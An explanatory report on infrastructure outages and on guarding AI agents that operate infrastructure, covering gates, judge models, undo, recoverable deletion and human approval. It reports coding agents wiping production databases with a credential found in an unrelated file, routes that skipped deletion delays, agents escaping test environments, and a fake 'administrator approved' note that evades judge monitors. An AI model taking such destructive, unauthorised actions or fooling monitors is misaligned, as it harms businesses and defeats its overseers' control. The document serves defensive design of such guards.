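On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in the London region lost power despite having two electricity feeds, batteries, generators and a standby controller. Technicians had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs when an underground cable fault cut off feed A. The controller should have started the generators. But its voltage sensors were on the supplier's side of the breakers, where feed B was still live, so it detected a working supply although no power was reaching the equipment.

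The standby controller ran the same logic and used the same sensors, so it made the same mistake. The controller also blocked staff when they tried to switch the supply remotely. The batteries ran out a few minutes after the fault, before staff could connect another supply.

A generator test six days earlier had found the problems that the repairs were meant to fix, but technicians opened the breaker only after that test. Google has since made the controllers check the breaker's position as well as the voltage, and staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

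Customers' programs then moved to two neighbouring zones and filled their spare capacity, which caused errors across the region. In an outage in Oregon in August 2026, fibre maintenance had reduced the capacity between data centres, and automatic rerouting failed to move traffic to links with spare capacity. The disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026).

### Recurring faults

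Several of these faults appear in more than one outage. The table lists them with the signs that engineers can look for.

| Fault | Symptom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The guard relies on the same input as the system it protects, or a backup on the same input as the main controller | Readings look normal while the service is failing | Google's London power failure |
| A limit has no fallback | Every server that receives the same bad input crashes | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
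| Nobody has used the fallback or off switch in these conditions | Service gets worse as soon as someone uses it | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
| A change reaches every location at once | Errors begin everywhere within seconds or minutes | Google Cloud, June 2025 |
| A check happens too early | Every check passes, and the failure comes later | AWS; Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 |
| A health check treats overload as a broken machine | Working machines keep restarting or leaving service | AWS; Azure OpenAI in Sweden |
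| Recovery tools depend on the failed system | People cannot log in, or the status page is down | Cloudflare, November 2025; Google Cloud, June 2025 |
| Load surges on restart | Errors continue after engineers have fixed the original fault | AWS; Google Cloud, June 2025 |

Learned components are particularly at risk of sharing a faulty input with their monitors, because it is often convenient to give both the same measurements. If a faulty sensor makes delays look short, a learned congestion controller may send too fast while its monitor reports nothing wrong. A monitor that uses a separate measurement, such as the receiver's record of late packets, could detect the problem.

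Recovery tools are easy to overlook because they work well on ordinary days. During Cloudflare's November outage, most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare's engineers also relied on the company's security products to access its systems. They have since built other ways to reach 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using emergency access in April 2026.

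### Why learned controllers may fail without a post-mortem

None of these outages began with a bad decision by a learned model. Cloudflare's November outage came closest, but the fault was in a file the model needed. This is only weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because their failures are less likely to lead to a public report.

When a guard works, such as when SOL withholds inaccurate predictions or Linux removes a stalled scheduler, customers may not notice the failure. The share of automatic indexes that Azure had to remove, for example, appeared in a research paper rather than a post-mortem.

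Without a guard, the harm often appears only as slowness. A congestion controller that sends too little data slows downloads, and users may blame their own connection. The operator's error counts can stay normal, as they did while Cloudflare's old software gave every visitor a score of zero.

Companies also have less reason to publish these failures. They write post-mortems to explain outages that customers have noticed, but a poor scheduling policy inside a data centre may only waste money, and describing it could reveal how a valuable system works. Operators can still find such failures themselves if they record how often and for how long each fallback takes over, and investigate any sudden rise even when no customer has complained.

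## Guarding AI agents that operate infrastructure

An AI agent can delete a service, whereas a learned controller that makes poor decisions may only slow it down. The agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's API (its interface for other programs). It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, repeating this until it outputs that the task is finished. Companies use agents to write software, change configurations and repair services. Some agents have destroyed live databases, and the people involved have published enough detail to show which guards were missing.

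### Documented damage

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one API call deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

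The agent had found the access token for this call in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's write-up for Railway, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway admits that its website did not make the choice obvious.

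Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used an older API route that carried it out immediately. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also had separate backups at another site, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable. Crane and Railway's chief executive both told Leib (2026) that Railway recovered the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of the chief executive contacting Crane (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

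Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what produced the command.

The second case, on 28 July 2026, involved a personal project. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to a live database and let it repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages such changes. One Prisma command compares two versions of a database using a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties at the start of every run. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables.

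Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the tables had held user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 descriptions of software tools. Prisma rebuilt most of the tables empty, but two disappeared because the project's outdated files did not describe them. The agent then stopped and reported the damage. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

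Amazon disputes the reported cause of a third case. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, of Reuters, summarise a February 2026 Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system in December 2025. According to the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that allowed too much access. It said the interruption was brief and affected only one cost-reporting service in one region, and denied that a second event had affected AWS.

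Both explanations can be true, since an agent may choose a drastic step and a badly set permission may let it through. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, which is a good reason to limit permissions for people and tools as well as agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and the EU may open formal investigations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

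### Guards that carry over

Credentials can limit what an agent does, as an action envelope limits a learned controller. If Crane's token had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. In the July case, a password for only a test database would have had the same effect. Engineers also have to keep broader credentials out of the agent's reach, since Cursor found Crane's token on the disk. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens that work only on projects the user picks. The connection also has a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong part of a permitted project. Abdelwahab's claim that the tool set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

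The check has to run outside the agent. Crane's agent had instructions against destructive actions, but nothing enforced them. The rule the agent quoted afterwards also mentioned only Git commands, while the damage came from a call to Railway. A check in Railway's API would have applied however the agent interpreted its instructions.

Delayed deletion protects against wrong commands that pass every check. Railway has extended its 48-hour delay to the API and to backups, so a customer who notices a mistake in time can cancel the deletion. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the trash, or it could remove the protection in its next command. The delay also helps only with the kinds of deletion it covers. Prisma emptied tables inside a running database, which a delay on deleting whole volumes would not have stopped. Recovering those tables requires frequent backups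 or a log that can restore the database to an earlier moment.

Engineers can also see what a change would do before it takes effect. Railway's dashboard collects changes in a list that a person can inspect and edit before applying them. Prisma's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a planned service that copies the live database, tries a change on the copy and reports the result. The agent would have a token for requesting changes but not the database password. Such a trial would reveal missing tables but could miss problems that occur only under live traffic.

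Finally, people have to practise restoring data. Although the backups existed, Railway could not tell Crane for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. A practice restore from the offsite copy would have shown in advance whether the data could be recovered.

### An open set of actions

A congestion controller outputs a number, which a guard can easily compare with a limit, but an agent can write any command, or a new program with the same effect as a forbidden command.

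Prisma's attempts to protect its users show how difficult it is to guard every destructive command. In 2025, Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* introduced a check on the command that resets a database. The check requires explicit permission if Prisma detects that one of several popular agents is running the command. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to a second command, which updates a database even if data is lost. Eleven days later, the agent in the July case wiped a database with a third command, whose stated purpose was only to compare versions.

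Madden, who works for Prisma, argues that warnings do not help much, because agents bypass them to finish a task. Some error messages name the option that turns the protection off. The new version of Prisma therefore has no reset command and no shadow database. It also records the version of each database's structure and refuses to apply a change planned for a different version. This check would stop many changes aimed at the wrong database.

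Removing a dangerous command from a tool is more reliable than trying to recognise every misuse of it, but this protects only users who go through that tool. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the database password from connecting directly and running any command. Credentials and backups therefore have to protect against dangerous commands that nobody anticipated.

### Undo in place of a fallback

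When a guard turns off a learned congestion controller, Cubic can set the next window, but no simple program can take over a half-finished repair from an agent. Stopping the agent may also be unsafe. For example, one repair plan for a cloud service shuts down all its copies, installs a fix and starts three copies again. If a guard stops the agent after the first command, the service stays down.

STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, divides repair work among four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither may change anything. A third carries out repairs, and as a fallback, a fourth undoes them if the severity score has risen. A lock allows only one agent at a time to make changes.

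Before each command that changes something, STRATUS saves the state of the affected part on a stack. To undo a repair, it restores the saved states in reverse order. For example, if a repair changed a service's configuration twice and then deleted a running copy of the service, STRATUS restores the copy, then reverses the second configuration change, then the first. The undo agent follows this procedure without relying on a language model's judgement.

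Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates failures in small cloud systems. STRATUS solved 9 using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while the best of the other agents solved 6. The researchers also tested STRATUS with some of its parts removed.

| Version | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and up to nine retries | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
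| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

Retries helped little without undo, because each new attempt started from the damage left by the last. Undo therefore made the agent more capable as well as safer, whereas most guards reduce performance. The difference undo made was large, though measured on a small sample. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) recommends rollback for agents' actions, but the study it cites for this is STRATUS itself.

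A second benchmark, ITBench, gave weaker evidence. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with about 9% for the benchmark's own agent. But it solved eight of those nine by restarting the failed parts, and the artificial faults did not come back after a restart, whereas a real misconfiguration or hardware defect would.

Both benchmarks count solved problems, so they do not measure how often undo restored the earlier state exactly. The lock covers only STRATUS's own agents, so if an engineer changes the same configuration during a repair, restoring the saved version could erase the engineer's work.

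### Which rules a gate can enforce

A *gate* is a check that allows or blocks each of an agent's calls before it runs. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can guarantee without ever blocking an agent that obeys them. The examples concern an assistant that sends emails and payments:

- **Payments to one recipient must not exceed a daily limit.** A gate can enforce this exactly with a counter for each recipient and day.
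- **Once the user withdraws permission, the assistant must send nothing more.** The gate only has to remember one fact.
- **The assistant must not email personal information to unapproved recipients.** A program can check the recipient, but someone or something has to judge whether the text contains personal information, and that judge can be wrong.
- **A confirmation must eventually follow every payment.** No gate can guarantee this. It cannot take a payment back if the confirmation never comes, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have sent the confirmation.

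In general, a gate can enforce a rule exactly if the rule is a safety property and the gate has the information to detect the step that would break it.

A guard that can delay an action has more power, because it could hold the payment until the confirmation was ready and then release both. Delayed deletion similarly gives an operator time to check what followed before the deletion becomes final.

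A guard can enforce a limit of five restarts an hour as easily as the payment limit. The rule "Do not delete anything important" is inexact, like the rule on personal information. Engineers can make it exact by marking every production database as protected, but then the guarantee holds only if the marks are correct.

Engineers would like to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray also proves that no program can do this in every case if the rules can use two counters that go both up and down, and can test whether a counter is zero. The check is always possible when counters only rise and the rules compare them with fixed limits. Caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions all fit this simpler form.

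### Judges that make mistakes

When a rule requires judgement, the judge is usually another language model. It gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless calls. The information available to the judges limits how good this trade-off can be, and combining judges that use only the same information cannot overcome that limit.

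Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. Engineers can use such examples to choose a blocking threshold that keeps the average share of missed violations below a target, with the same kind of calculation that bounds a query's running time. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block every instruction, because only half of the 35 attacks were used to set the threshold and a 5% guarantee needs at least 19. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

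Long tasks need stricter thresholds. Suppose an agent makes up to 50 calls and the operator accepts a 1% risk of a violation in the whole task. The simplest method divides the risk equally among the calls, so the judge may miss at most 0.02% of violations at each call. Engineers would need at least 4,999 examples of violations to guarantee this. Ray shows that setting the threshold on whole tasks instead reduces the minimum to 99 examples, but each example must then be a complete task.

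These guarantees also assume that future violations resemble the examples, but an attacker can design violations that don't. When Ray added to each attack a short note claiming that an administrator had approved it, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold.

The same call can also be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. In another test, Ray showed judges pairs of identical calls, one instructed by the user and the other by untrusted text that the agent had read. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion did in 56%, barely better than chance. A gate must therefore be given the source of each instruction, and its judge must be able to use that information.

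### What happens after a block

A blocked agent usually tries something else. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. A judge scores their calls equally well. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. The two agents look the same in recordings made without a gate, so analyzing such recordings cannot show how well a gate will work. Replayed video sessions had a similar flaw.

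Ray therefore ran an agent on 949 tasks that contained attacks, first without a gate and then with each of two.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The first gate stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking most calls. The second interfered much less, and its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. The agent was a small model that completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so results with current agents may be quite different.

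In a separate experiment, Ray ran 389 tasks with and without each gate and compared the results task by task. With the first gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, but 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the second, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can lead an agent into a violation it would otherwise have avoided. A count of blocked attacks would not reveal the attacks that succeeded only with a gate present, though some of these may be due to chance if the agent's choices vary from run to run.

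A gate does better if it takes earlier attempts into account. In a small mathematical model of an agent that may retry once, Ray compared three types of gate, each chosen to minimize average loss while keeping the risk of a violation at 5%. The loss includes harmless calls that the gate blocks. It was 0.55 for a gate that used the full history, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

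### A guardrail that learns to recover

A guard can learn what to do in place of an action it blocks. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a small language model to act as both monitor and fallback. They call it ReGuard, but it is unrelated to the tool of the same name that searches for failures in network controllers.

The designer first defines a margin, ℓ, which is positive in acceptable states and negative after a failure. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The model then learns to estimate this value:

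V(z) = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ(s) )

z is the model's representation of the situation, based on the text it has received, and s is the actual state at each later moment. V is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does everything it can to stay safe. Failure is unavoidable exactly when V is negative. The guardrail estimates the same quantity for each proposed action and replaces the action with its own if the estimate is zero or negative.

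In a simulated driving task, the agent read descriptions of nearby obstacles and chose when to steer. With ReGuard making every decision, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version given the exact position instead of a text description succeeded in 85% of runs and failed in 13%. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, succeeded in 40% and failed in 59%.

The researchers also used ReGuard to protect other models, and compared it with a classifier that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but it did not help more cars reach their goal, and a real car cannot freeze in front of an obstacle. Adding a good recovery policy to the classifier hardly helped. The classifier had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm too late for recovery. Engineers therefore need to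 design the monitor for a particular fallback.

ReGuard itself was overconfident about recovery. In cases where its fallback would have failed, it recognised the danger only 56% of the time.

The other tests were narrower. In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to get the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 carts, the same as GPT-4o, while unguarded small models succeeded with 4 or 5. In the third task, ReGuard gave advice to a simulated driver, and the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, it fell from 68% to 57%. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so this task mainly tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver.

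Training requires a simulator that shows when an action leads to harm. Such a simulator is fairly easy to build for a car or a shopping cart. A simulator for a company's infrastructure would need to reproduce its data, traffic and dependencies well enough to show that deleting one disk stops the booking system. Pandya and colleagues list the need for a simulator as a limitation. Another limitation they list is that each guardrail is trained for one fixed definition of harm.

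### Combining a gate with recoverable deletion

In a hypothetical company, agents make 200,000 calls a month, of which 200 would delete data that the company needs. A gate blocks 99% of these destructive calls and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore misses 2 destructive calls and blocks 999 harmless ones. Only 198 of the 1,197 blocked calls, about one in six, are destructive, because harmless calls are so much more common.

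The company can also keep everything that agents delete for another seven days. The table assumes that this covers every destructive call and that someone always notices a mistaken deletion before the seven days are up.

| Guard | Permanent losses | Restores | Harmless calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 2 | 0 | 999 |
| Recoverable deletion | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 999 |
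| Recoverable deletion and a looser gate | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The looser gate catches 90% of destructive calls and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. Without recoverable deletion, the calls it misses would cause 20 permanent losses a month, which most companies would not accept. With recoverable deletion, the company may prefer the looser gate's 18 extra restores to the stricter gate's 899 extra interruptions, depending on how long a restore takes.

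Making deletions recoverable for a week is not enough on its own, because people do not notice every loss in that time. A table used only for the month-end accounts could be lost permanently. If 10% of deletions go unnoticed that long, the company permanently loses data 20 times a month without a gate and about once every five months with the stricter gate.

Retries weaken this gate too. If an agent rewrites each blocked command and tries up to ten times, and the gate's errors are independent, about 19 of the 200 destructive calls get through instead of 2. A simple remedy is to suspend the agent after two or three blocks and ask a person to review them.

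### Human approval

People often know things that the agent does not, such as which disk a business depends on. Crane argues that every destructive operation should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as by text message or email to the owner. In the PocketOS case, a message that named the live volume would probably have been enough. Amazon responded to the Kiro incident by requiring a second person to review access to production systems.

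The objection is that people who approve many harmless requests start to approve everything. Older versions of Prisma asked the user for permission to reset a database and erase its contents, which left the user, in Madden's words, "One `y` away from disaster." In the hypothetical company, reviewers would spend 40 hours a month on 1,197 blocked calls, at two minutes each. Five out of six of these calls are harmless. If habit leads reviewers to approve 10% of the destructive ones, about 20 more get through, ten times as many as the gate missed. Refusing all blocked calls automatically would be safer, but the agents could then never make a legitimate change that the gate had blocked by mistake.

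The objection is strongest when requests are frequent and hard to understand. A reviewer in the July case would have seen a command to compare two versions of a database, with a long address among its settings, and might well have approved it. A warning such as "This will erase 22 tables in the live database" would have been much harder to miss. Prisma's new update command lists each destructive step before it runs. However, a user can accept the list in advance by adding an option to the command, and so can an agent unless something outside the agent prevents it.

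The system also has to enforce approval, so that an agent's credentials don't allow it to skip that step. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that the coding agent Kiro normally needed two people to sign off on its changes, but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

An operator can keep approval requests rare by letting agents make reversible changes freely and asking a person only about changes that cannot be undone. If deleted data can be recovered, most deletions need no approval. The remaining requests, such as to permanently erase a backup or message every customer, are few enough for someone to read each one properly.
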